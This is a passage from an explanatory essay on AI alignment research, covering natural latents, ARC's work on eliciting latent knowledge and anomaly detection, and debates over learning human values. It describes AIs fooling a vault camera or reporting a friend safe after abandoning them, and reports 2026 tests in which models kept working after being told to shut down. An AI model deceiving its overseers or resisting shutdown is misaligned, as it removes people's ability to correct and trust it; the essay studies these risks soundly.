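Wentworth's argument starts from a gas, in which collisions between molecules amplify any small error about their positions. After a short time, only a few quantities, such as total energy and volume, are useful for prediction, even to a superintelligence. Wentworth and Lorell add two reasons to expect different minds to converge on the same concepts. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what two observables share, so it suits a mind with limited capacity to pass information around. It is also the largest variable that can be learned from either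 observable alone, so it suits a mind that can't rely on any single source.

The argument works well for gases, but a commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* doubted that it extends to the concepts that matter most for alignment. Love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural concepts for people because of how human minds work, and much less natural for an AI. The theory allows a partial reply, since people are part of the world an AI has to predict. An AI that never feels love may still need something like the concept to explain both what a person writes in letters and how that person behaves. But that concept would be suited to predicting people, and the commenter's deeper point was about how people extend their values to new situations as they learn and reflect. This may also depend on the design of human minds, in which case an AI might not form a matching concept by itself.

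A capable agent can also make shared concepts less reliable by changing the world it models. The conditions for a natural latent refer to a particular probability distribution over the observables. If the agent heats one side of the gas, the chunks no longer have a common temperature, so no one can infer the state of the whole from either chunk. An agent trying to produce as much of something as possible will tend to create unusual situations, where a concept that used to be natural may no longer meet the conditions.

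Average errors can hide this. Most of the 0.058 bits of uncertainty in the coin example comes from the roughly 6% of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of a half. For the fairest of these, one batch barely helps predict the majority in the other. An agent that could choose which coins to make could make only perfectly fair ones, raising the uncertainty from 0.058 bits to nearly 1. Wentworth and Lorell's bound would still be correct for the new distribution, but it would no longer guarantee much.

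### Finding a concept and pursuing it

Even if all this worked and people could reliably find "diamond" in an AI's model however the model changed, they would still have to make the AI want diamonds. Soares calls identifying the concept "step one" in the larger challenge of directing an AI's motivation at it. Soares and Fallenstein warned that an AI might understand its makers' concepts and still not be motivated by them.

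Wentworth's plan includes this step, which he calls "Retarget the Search". It involves finding a suitable goal among the AI's concepts, then redirecting the AI's search for plans toward that goal. This could be a fairly small change if the AI has one general search process with a separate place for the target. If its goals are spread across many habits and rules of thumb, there may be no such place. Natural latents concern how a model explains observations, so they don't settle which kind of AI people will build.

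Choosing the target is also harder for human values than for diamonds. The commenter on the 2025 update thought that, unless the AI shared the design of the human mind, people would have to point it at something indirect, such as what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. An AI might have no concept of that until somebody taught it, and it isn't clear how anyone would then connect the concept to the AI's search.

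A reliable way to detect an AI's concepts would be valuable even if nobody could redirect the AI's goals toward them. People could use it to check whether an AI represents its overseers, or whether its concept of being switched off covers its copies running elsewhere. Designers using Nayebi's approach would need something like this before they could trust their score for a working off-switch. They would still have to train the agent to care about that score.

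## Is it easier to elicit what an AI knows than to match its concepts to ours?

If people could ask an AI plain questions and rely on the answers, they would have less need for a theory of its concepts. Getting such answers is the problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), then headed by Paul Christiano, made it the focus of its work in December 2021. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes ELK as closely related to ontology identification. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) credit MIRI with working on that problem long before they did. They considered the title "narrow ontology identification", but after talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI, they decided that their focus was different enough to need a new name. They stated the hard part of the problem in their own way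 and explained what they had changed.

### The guarded vault

In ARC's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to operate. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show for a given sequence of actions. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others might let a thief take it and put a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. Extra cameras help only until the AI finds a plan that fools all of them.

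The predictor must in some sense know about the picture, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. ARC proposes adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can mark its answers only when they know the truth, so they train it on simple cases and hope its answers stay true in complicated ones.

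At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's model and reports that. A "human simulator" uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
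| Clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| Theft hidden by a perfect picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data with reliable labels, and both reporters get them right. If human labellers make mistakes, the simulator even scores higher, because it copies the mistakes. An AI that searches for plans the simulator rates highly will again fool the camera. ELK thus deals with cases outside Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee, which covers only concepts that the shared observations reveal.

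### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC works on the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes an AI for which that method would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject the proposal, even if such an AI is unlikely.

Better labels are an obvious thing to try. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gives a wrong answer and is penalised in training. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred flaws gets every training case right, but it would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants could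 teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues point out that gradient descent might acquire some knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow, so the predictor could still know things its overseers don't.

If labels can't distinguish the two reporters, training could favour the simpler one. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's model and ours. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes a million parameters and the dictionary ten thousand. A penalty on complexity then favours the translator. But the size of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, the dictionary has to translate fields into atoms, atoms into molecules, and molecules into diamonds. It might need ten million parameters, in which case the same penalty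 favours the simulator.

A cleverer proposal penalises a reporter for waiting to answer. The predictor works out events roughly in order and produces the video last. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief took the diamond, but the simulator needs the video. In the counterexample, a careful thief first rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still uncertain. A reporter can therefore save time by answering "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is settled. If the thief then takes the diamond, this reporter will have given the wrong answer before the translator could give the right one.

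The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later collected proposals from outsiders. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary, because a translator, unlike a simulator, distinguishes situations that look identical on camera. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that varies its answers by choosing some at random.

These counterexamples show that particular methods fail, but nobody has proved that ELK is impossible. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

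### Why narrow questions might be enough

ARC asks only for answers to "narrow" questions, which people already understand and which would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was going on. If an AI makes a strawberry from scratch, whether the result is really a strawberry has no clear answer, so ELK doesn't require one. But people can ask why the object on camera looks like a strawberry, and the reporter should be able to distinguish "someone picked it from a plant" from "something happened that you wouldn't understand". It should also be able to distinguish a video of healthy people from a video of actors or automata.

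This removes much of the problem MIRI posed. MIRI's diamond maximiser would search every possible arrangement of matter for the one that scores highest, so it would have to judge whether very strange arrangements of carbon count as diamond. The vault only has to protect a diamond that already exists.

Christiano and colleagues argue that narrow answers could be enough to guide even a very powerful AI. A person can judge whether a possible version of themselves tomorrow has eaten, is unharmed and has lived through a normal day, and use that to choose which version to trust with later decisions. That version chooses the next, and so on. People far along this chain may have learned enough to judge what should happen in the long run, and the AI acts on its best prediction of their judgement. In practice, it would keep people safe, acquire resources on their behalf and wait for instructions. It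 would not need a definition of human values. Borderline cases would hardly matter, because something has already gone wrong if it is unclear whether people are alive and well.

The approach is weakest against manipulation that looks harmless at every step. Suppose someone watches a ten-second advertisement designed to make them want, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. No narrow question reveals the problem. ARC tentatively proposes considering many possible versions of the person, each of whom saw a different advertisement. Nearly all of them would dislike the paperclip future, so they would outvote the one who wants it.

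But the majority isn't always right. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, most versions of a person would be mad, and they would outweigh the few who breathed ordinary air. ARC would need a further rule that favours the conditions people are adapted to. It would also need the AI to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, which may be another unsolved problem. So restricting ELK to narrow questions makes it easier partly by leaving some of the work of specifying values to this chain of delegation.

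### Estimating behaviour from structure

In 2021, ARC was most excited about examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. Both reporters' answers will usually imply that a diamond in the room at 10 minutes is still there at 11. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor represents diamonds as things that stay put, while the simulator's are consistent because they are chosen to form a story that people would believe. If researchers could state such reasons precisely, they could train a reporter to be consistent for the first reason.

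ARC proposes to make the reason for a system's behaviour precise with a heuristic argument, which estimates how the system behaves from its structure instead of from samples of its behaviour. Suppose a program causes a disaster only if three components misfire together, and each misfires on one input in a thousand. If they have no known connection, the estimate is one disaster in a billion inputs. A test on a million inputs would probably find no disasters, so it couldn't distinguish this rate from zero. If someone then notices that the second component always misfires when the first does, the estimate rises to one in a million. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be wrong, but people can correct it by pointing out structure it missed.

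Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this to the vault. Researchers would first find an explanation of why the predicted video shows a diamond in ordinary cases. For each new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted video. If the diamond appears on camera because of a picture, the usual explanation fails and the system raises an alarm. Researchers would not have to find the concept "diamond" in the predictor's model or understand how the tampering works.

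This would avoid the need to match concepts, but it is not yet precise. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. A definition would also have to distinguish tampering from harmless novelty, since a new lamp changes the reasons for the image too.

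### What ARC can estimate so far

In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor found ELK philosophically sensible but had trouble thinking of experiments to run on current models. By then ARC had reorganised its work around the "matching sampling principle". Jacob Hilton, who leads ARC's research, explains this principle in the talk *Low probability estimation* as the conjecture that whatever random sampling can estimate, a "mechanistic" algorithm can estimate at least as well by using the system's structure. He also reports that methods that look inside a network beat naive sampling at estimating how often it produces rare outputs.

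A mechanistic algorithm never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. ARC illustrates this with the numbers up to $2^{30}$. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 60 of 100 examined numbers score +1 and 40 score −1, sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. The mechanistic method starts by assuming that the scores balance out and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The 100 numbers therefore contribute only their own total of 20, and the estimate is $20/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000002.

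ARC's best result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. Given a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, its algorithm estimates the average output over random inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\,f_\theta(x),$$

to within a chosen error, averaged over random choices of the weights, and needs less computation than sampling does. A single neuron shows the idea. Suppose it adds 3 times one input to 4 times another, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so the average output is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 2.0$. An estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.3. Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer independent or bell-shaped, so the algorithm tracks increasingly detailed statistics from layer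 to layer. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms for such networks.

The guarantee is an average over networks with random weights, but trained weights are far from random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to identify the structure that training adds and pass it to the estimator as advice. The ARC researcher admits that they don't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks in its own test collection.

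Cryptography suggests a further obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer could tell which of two programs a scrambled version came from, provided the two have the same length and always give the same outputs. If something scrambled a network's weights in this way, studying them after training could be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the whole training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. ARC also needs some description of the inputs a deployed AI will receive, such as how many people want help with homework. It is willing to learn this from samples, arguing that nothing has shaped the outside world to look good to people, as training may have shaped a model.

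### When an AI outgrows its reporter

Soares placed ELK among the plans that assume away the central difficulty. An AI might gain its most dangerous abilities by some route other than gradient descent, a possibility Soares also raised against Hebbar's argument. In that case, further training might not easily correct whatever the reporter revealed. The AI's concepts might also change too fast for the reporter to keep up. Soares compared this to scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout evolution. They learn to decode vision rather well, but then one species invents abstract mathematics, and their tools can't interpret its thoughts about topology. A reporter that did keep up would itself have to be very capable, and someone would have to make sure it stayed honest.

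Two people from ARC replied in the comments, rather differently. One said that ELK is meant to be an ingredient of outer alignment, which means rewarding an AI for the right things, and not a solution to the sharp left turn. The sharp left turn falls mainly under inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained AI pursues what its trainers rewarded. The correction to Soares's description is fair, but it means that ELK leaves his main worry to other research. ARC had been more ambitious in 2021, when it expected the same techniques to help detect an AI that behaves well only during training.

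Christiano defended ELK against Soares's criticism by saying that ARC wants to update the reporter alongside the predictor, not train a separate AI to decode the predictor from outside. The task at each training step is then to turn a reporter that worked before a small change into one that works after it. He found the objection about new concepts too vague to test, because it seemed to amount only to the claim that ELK might be unsolvable. He asked for a concrete example of a computation that a reporter couldn't follow.

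Christiano is right that ARC allows for new concepts. Its standard requires a reporter to work however gradient descent shapes the AI, so a method that failed on alien concepts would not count as a solution. Soares's point about other sources of ability is stronger. An AI that learns a lot while it is running could change its concepts between two training steps, when nobody is updating the reporter. Christiano and colleagues treat such learners as a separate difficulty and have only a rough hope of handling them by applying ELK again to whatever learns inside the AI. They couldn't say whether the part they had studied was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

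### Harder than MIRI's problem, and easier

MIRI's diamond maximiser could use unlimited computing power, and its designers could build it however they liked. A solution to ARC's problem has to work on whatever gradient descent produces, and require only slightly more resources than training the same AI without it. That makes ARC's problem harder, but it is easier in another way, because ARC needs answers only about clear cases and doesn't require the AI to care about diamonds. Christiano and colleagues list several other problems they set aside, including the complexity of human values, the incentives of powerful optimisers and the meaning of corrigibility. Much of this was central to MIRI's work.

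ARC's failure to find a worst-case solution is weak evidence that getting honest answers from real systems is hard. ARC rejects a method if it would fail on some conceivable AI, even one that nobody ever builds. Its researchers thought it plausible that real networks mostly use familiar concepts, in which case simple training might produce an honest reporter.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and MIRI both face the problem of how to refer to the diamond itself and not its appearance, and ARC's current plan postpones it. An estimator can answer questions that have precise definitions, such as how likely it is that investigators would find something badly wrong after the AI acts. That question doesn't cover a deception that no investigation would uncover. Christiano, a researcher at ARC, hopes eventually to define a diamond as whatever causes certain patterns in what people observe, but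 says he is far from a complete account. He also thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is choosing what to align an AI to.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, calls its plan an ambitious bet. The plan depends on two assumptions. One is that everything a trained network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network was, and he puts the chance of that below 50%. If both hold, developers could learn that a model was likely to cause a recognisable disaster before it had ever done so. That would be a large gain in safety even without a definition of "diamond". Christiano presents the plan as a backup in case existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he puts the chance of that at 20–30%.

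## Has learning human values from data replaced the problem of specifying them?

Even an AI that answered every question honestly would still need a goal. Value specification, the last of MIRI's four problems, was about conveying that goal. People can now describe an outcome to a language model, ask whether it would be good or bad, and usually get a sensible answer. Some conclude that this part of alignment turned out to be easy. Others, including people at MIRI, reply that it was never the hard part. Much of the disagreement is over whether MIRI was worried about writing human values down, getting an AI to understand them, or getting it to act on them.

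### What MIRI wrote between 2014 and 2017

Yudkowsky had given up on writing values down by 2007. In an essay from that year, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he imagined someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building. This person has a machine that can make any outcome more likely, but it accepts only requests stated as physical measurements, so the owner asks for the mother to get as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of a person's morality.

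Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, reached a similar conclusion about AI, calling it "difficult if not impossible" to specify values by hand. Programmers can't write down rules for recognising cats either, but they can train a system to do it. Soares suggested that an AI might likewise learn values from outcomes that people had labelled good or bad. The paper came out on 29 January 2015 (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). The previous month's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, already had a section called "The Value Learning Problem", which is called "Value Specification" in a later version, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*. So learning values from data was part of MIRI's own plan, not a replacement that later researchers introduced.

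MIRI did not expect the obstacle to be getting an AI to understand what people want. Soares wrote in the January paper that an AI clever enough to work out what its makers meant "is not compelled to act accordingly". Yudkowsky made the same point that year in an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). In his version of the smiling-faces example, an AI at first makes real people smile, which seems to confirm the method, and later fills the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

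But Soares also saw difficulties between understanding and acting, in turning examples or a model of a person into something an AI could safely pursue:

- The examples may have gaps. In a well-known story, a classifier that seemed to detect tanks had only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day.
- An AI could ask people about the gaps, but it might ask in a useless order. It could spend a week on wind patterns and another on elevation, and get round to whether brains matter after its programmers had lost interest.
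- People may be misinformed. Suppose an operator wants a friend taken into hiding. The AI could abandon the friend, spend the savings on the operator and report that the friend is safe. An operator who believed the report would prefer this.
- An AI that serves people's preferences may do best by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

Soares concluded that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human is no easy task". Yudkowsky's *Value identification problem* (December 2015) described a similar task as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from non-valuable outcomes". In the *Fantasia* talk, which MIRI published in 2017, Soares said the critical work was designing a good process for learning values and making sure that the part of the AI that chooses actions uses the result.

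### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, drew on passages like these to argue that MIRI should have become more optimistic. The argument has four steps:

1. MIRI expected it to be hard to give a machine a usable account of human values, as well as hard to make the machine care about them.
2. The account only had to be about as good as an ordinary person's judgement.
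3. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave answers about good and bad outcomes that were approaching that standard.
4. So one part of alignment was easier than MIRI had expected.

Barnett's argument depends on the difference between understanding human values and giving a usable account of them. An AI might understand what people want but lie about it or say nothing. GPT-4 answers when people ask, so a programmer could in principle use its answers to score outcomes for another system. Barnett did not say that MIRI had expected AIs to misunderstand people or that GPT-4 cared about human values, and left open whether alignment as a whole is easy.

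Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because of how much must go into an AI's *preferences*, regardless of what it can predict. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* making the same point. Barnett pointed out that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

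Soares defended the same reading by quoting an abstract of the value-learning paper, which said that a machine that understood its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". That sentence isn't in the abstract MIRI released in January 2015, which is about how what people formally specify could fail to match what they intend. The body of the January paper contains both ideas. The texts therefore support Barnett's first step, but not the view that MIRI thought only motivation was hard.

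The second step is more doubtful. Barnett's evidence was that Yudkowsky's essay describes capturing "all the judgments you would make", which an ordinary person's brain already contains. But in 2015 Soares also wanted an account that stays correct when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest. An earlier proposal was to train a recogniser of happy faces and have an AI maximise what it recognised. Soares objected that a recogniser can work on every face people have ever seen and still give its top score to cheap animatronics. The goal would contain no information about how big the smiling things should be or whether they matter morally, so the AI wouldn't be misreading it.

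Suppose an AI can choose among a million plans, and a judge rates all but ten of them correctly. Those ten would be disastrous, but the judge rates them above all the others. The judge is 99.999% accurate, and someone who picked a plan at random would have a one in 100,000 chance of getting one of the ten. An AI that picks the top-rated plan gets one of them every time. GPT-4's good answers to ordinary moral questions show that its judgments are accurate on average, but not how many disastrous plans it would rate above all the others.

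In the discussion of Barnett's post, Soares likewise said that the hard part of specifying values is singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", and that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough to do this. Barnett asked what people could do here that models would still fail at by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it came up with the idea of having them work out what people would want on reflection. That would test originality more than moral judgement, and Soares admitted that it was only loosely related to the ability in question.

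Barnett also quotes a concession from MIRI's side that it hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early. Stuart Russell's expectations in 2016 were closer. He wrote in Scientific American that machines would learn about human values from written and filmed records, and that algorithms able to understand such records would be much easier to build than superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought the central role of language models made success slightly more likely, since English sentences might come to play an essential part in an AI's thinking, but that the opacity of neural networks lowered the chances by much more.

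### A short message

One commenter on Barnett's post restated the dispute in terms of information. In this version, if human values are complicated, an AI won't come to care about them by chance, because they are a very small target. Barnett would reply that a very short instruction now specifies them: call GPT and ask it what's good. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary.

A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves any of the alignment problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger is slower than the AI, knows nothing about the decision and can't follow the AI's reasoning, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. That is a real advantage, and it answers the objection that a human judge couldn't keep up. But it doesn't help with the friend in hiding. If the AI describes its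 plans to the language model, a misleading description will get a favourable answer. The language model would need a reliable way to find out what the AI knows, which is the problem ARC set out to solve.

Yudkowsky also thought that everyday morality was the wrong thing to extract. He would rather give an early superintelligence goals such as corrigibility or low impact, which people don't have themselves. Another commenter replied that people write about those concepts too, so models can learn them from the same text. It seems that models can learn a definition of corrigibility this way. But Harms's failed measure of human power shows that a plausible description of corrigibility can still go badly wrong when an agent maximises it.

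### Aiming an AI at all

In 2022 Soares wrote that working out how to aim an artificial general intelligence at anything is harder than working out where to aim it. He still thought it hopeless to write down what goodness is, but expected people to get around that by specifying a process for finding out what humans value. For a first system, he recommended a simple, limited goal instead. None of the passages from 2014 to 2017 ranks the two tasks this way, and in the 2017 talk they appear side by side.

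If Soares's ranking is right, Barnett's conclusion can be true and make little difference, because even a perfect description of human values doesn't help if we can't make an AI pursue them. Vojta Kovařík, who shared MIRI's reading of the history, saw the remaining problem differently. He thought current models do care about people's preferences, in some sense, and the difficulty is to make powerful AIs care *robustly*. This would require them to have no competing aims, carry their values over to new situations, and keep those values under much more intense optimisation.

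The shutdown tests of 2026 give a small example of models knowing what people want but not doing it. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, models sometimes kept working after confirming that a request to stop was genuine. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, Grok 4 usually kept working even when told to allow the shutdown, until that instruction took priority over all others.

These models had evidently understood what people wanted, but conflicting instructions may explain much of what they did. So the results confirm that understanding a request isn't enough to make a model carry it out, but they are poor evidence that the models have goals of their own. The results also don't test Soares's prediction about much more capable systems.

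### Inferring values from behaviour

While this argument was going on, other researchers were working on a mathematical account of learning values. In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot share the same score. The score depends on a quantity $\theta$ that represents what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$ and the robot doesn't, so the robot treats the person's actions as evidence:

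$$P(\theta\mid a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The off-switch game is a special case of a more general game in which the person also has a reason to teach the robot. For example, someone who wants two flowerbeds watered might water a little of each instead of finishing the nearer one, so that the robot learns about both.

Because $\theta$ is fixed, the robot can't raise its score by changing the person's tastes, which removes one of the problems on Soares's list. But real people's tastes do change, and the game doesn't specify which version the robot should serve. More importantly, although $\theta$ itself doesn't have to be written down, somebody still has to supply $P(a\mid\theta)$, a model of how people behave given what they want.

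Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour can't supply that model. They describe a person by a pair: a reward function, which says what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Suppose someone buys cigarettes on 80% of days. A common model of imperfect choice gives

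$$P(\text{buy})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta r}}$$

where $r$ is how much better off the person is for buying, by their own values, and $\beta$ is how rational they are. At least three accounts fit:

| Account of the smoker | Rationality $\beta$ | Value of buying $r$ | Predicted purchases | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cigarettes and mostly acts on it | 1 | 1.39 | 80% | Fetch them |
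| Wants to avoid them and mostly does the opposite | −1 | −1.39 | 80% | Hide them |
| Buys from habit and doesn't care | Not applicable | 0 | 80% | Nothing |

More observations won't help, since all three accounts predict every purchase equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest account doesn't help. Reversing both the values and the rationality takes only a few extra symbols, and the true account, with all of a person's actual biases, may be much more complicated than any of the three.

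An assumption that doesn't come from behaviour can break the tie, for example that people's regrets are better evidence of their values than their habits are. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and language models pick them up from text in which people discuss addiction, mistakes and second thoughts. Writing is also a kind of behaviour, so the theorem still applies, and designers have to decide to trust what people write after calm reflection. The theorem shows that designers need to make some such choice, but it doesn't show that a good one is hard to find.

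The friend in hiding raises a separate problem, which UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as open. There, a "hidden reward" $R^*$ depends on the true state of the world, while the AI gets only observations and occasional ratings from people. If "friend safe" and "friend abandoned" look the same to everyone who gives ratings, no number of ratings can reveal the difference in value between them. The institute asks when $R^*$ can be identified, and whether an AI could otherwise learn limits

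$$\underline{R}\le R^*\le\overline{R}$$

that are tight enough to rule out catastrophes. An AI that judged plans by the lower limit would rescue the friend if it knew that abandonment might be terrible. It would still have to notice that the ratings left this possibility open. Kosoy's work on hidden rewards is one of the few starting points that the institute cites.

### A smiling face with SAD written on it

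Armstrong later worked with Rebecca Gorman on concept extrapolation, which is about what an AI should do when its training examples no longer determine what a concept means. In an exchange that Soares published in 2022, Armstrong explained why this should matter for advanced AI. He said that simple stand-ins for a goal work in familiar settings but stop matching the goal when the AI acquires a more detailed model of the world. He wanted the AI's goal to be updated in the same step as its model, so that any gain in capability would come with a change in alignment.

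Their benchmark is a toy version of the problem. The labelled images show happy faces with the word HAPPY on them and sad faces with the word SAD, so a classifier could learn either the expression or the word. The unlabelled images include mismatches, such as a smiling face with SAD written on it. A good algorithm should detect that two features fit the labels, keep both as candidates, and ask a person to label one mismatched image, which would show which feature was intended.

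Finding out which features of a situation matter by asking people takes more questions as the number of features grows. If exactly one of eight features matters, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions can find it, but if any combination might matter, there are 256 possibilities and it takes at least eight questions. Real situations have far more than eight features, which is why Soares worried in 2015 about an AI that asks about the wind before it asks about more important features.

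Soares said that having a system ask for labels on ambiguous data was a shallow idea, but worth implementing. He would be glad to have it as an extra safeguard, but didn't see how it would help anyone point a highly capable AI at a concept. Rob Bensinger of MIRI expected little overlap between making an image classifier cautious and making a general AI safe, and compared them to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. Gorman agreed that alignment isn't just a larger version of making today's systems robust, but answered that foundations have to start with something people can study now. She added that some methods may carry over, which she called a hopeful statement. Armstrong said that after years of philosophy and mathematics, experiments had become the better source of theoretical insight. Soares had asked for an example of work on image classifiers that would help with a sharp left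 turn, and neither Gorman nor Armstrong gave one. That September, in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong still called concept extrapolation "the very center" of alignment.

Whether the benchmark is a substitute problem depends on which MIRI text one compares it with. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists "ambiguity identification" as an open technical problem and calls for research on queries "similar to previous training data but differ[ing] along the ambiguous axis". A smiling face with SAD written on it is such a query. The same topic is the first of eight in a machine learning agenda by Taylor et al. (2016). Armstrong and Gorman were therefore working on a small case of a problem that MIRI had posed, while Soares judged the result by a different problem that he had since come to regard as central. His objection is reasonable, but it also reflects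 a change in MIRI's account of what mattered most.

### Reading values from a description of the user

Kosoy's proposal is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted in 2017. An Arbital article that Barnett quotes describes the ideal solution as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and outputs how valuable that universe is to people. According to the article, critics had rejected every formal proposal for learning such a function.

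In 2022 Kosoy suggested one, called PreDCA, which builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism. The AI first looks for agents among the computations that the universe is running. It picks out those whose choices could have prevented the AI from existing, and a further rule selects the intended user from among them. It then works out what that user wants and pursues it. If the user follows policy $\pi$, a candidate utility function $U$ gets a weight of

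$$P(U)\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi'}\big[\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]\big]}$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $U$, and $\pi'$ is a policy chosen at random. A goal is therefore plausible if it is simple and if few random policies would achieve it as well as the user does. Suppose one random policy in a thousand would keep the user as warm as the user's own policy does, while half would collect as many pebbles. Wanting warmth then gets 500 times as much support from behaviour as wanting pebbles, enough to outweigh a description nearly 9 bits longer.

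This breaks Armstrong and Mindermann's tie. If the user really wanted to be cold, nearly every random policy would do better, so that account gets almost no support. This result depends on assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want, which is sensible in general but wrong in particular cases. Taken alone, the smoker's purchases would count as evidence of wanting cigarettes. A full description of the smoker would also cover what they would do in situations that never arise, such as being offered a painless cure, and that could outweigh the purchases. But a bias that distorted nearly all of someone's choices would still look like a value.

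Kosoy has addressed the obstacle as Yudkowsky stated it, by replacing the missing function with a definition that people can criticise. The definition assumes that people have something like a utility function, which the Meaning Alignment Institute denies. It also inherits a limitation of physicalist agents, which can't prefer that fewer computations run. Nobody could run the definition on a real brain.

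### What each approach leaves to be done

The first three of the four questions get different answers for each approach:

| Approach | Where the original obstacle went | Main assumption | If the AI becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model | Overcome for ordinary questions | The model gets accurate descriptions, and nothing searches for its mistakes | A stronger search finds more of the mistakes |
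| Assistance games | Moved into a model of how behaviour reflects values | That model is roughly right | With a wrong model, the AI becomes more certain of the wrong values |
| Concept extrapolation | Partly overcome, for gaps the AI can detect | The AI asks about the gaps that matter | New concepts may appear faster than people can answer questions |
| Kosoy's proposal | Moved into a definition of what an agent wants | People are fairly good at pursuing consistent goals | Better knowledge of the user helps, if the definition is right |

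The approaches also differ in how they treat Soares's problem of aiming. Assistance games and Kosoy's proposal assume that the AI pursues the person's values because its designers built it to. That assumption is fair for a machine built to such a design, but companies train neural networks, and nobody knows how to ensure that training produces an agent of this kind. Ordinary training does give language models a good account of human values, but no theorem connects that account to what they will do.

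Whether a learned account of values is good enough for safety depends heavily on how hard an AI optimises for it. Soares wrote in a 2015 footnote that "limited optimization" looked promising. In the example with a million plans, an AI that chose at random from the top-rated 1% would pick a disastrous plan about once in a thousand tries, instead of every time. That rate might be acceptable for a system that makes a few important decisions, each checked by people, but it would be far too high for one that makes thousands of unchecked decisions a day.

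## Were MIRI's own formulations the right ones?

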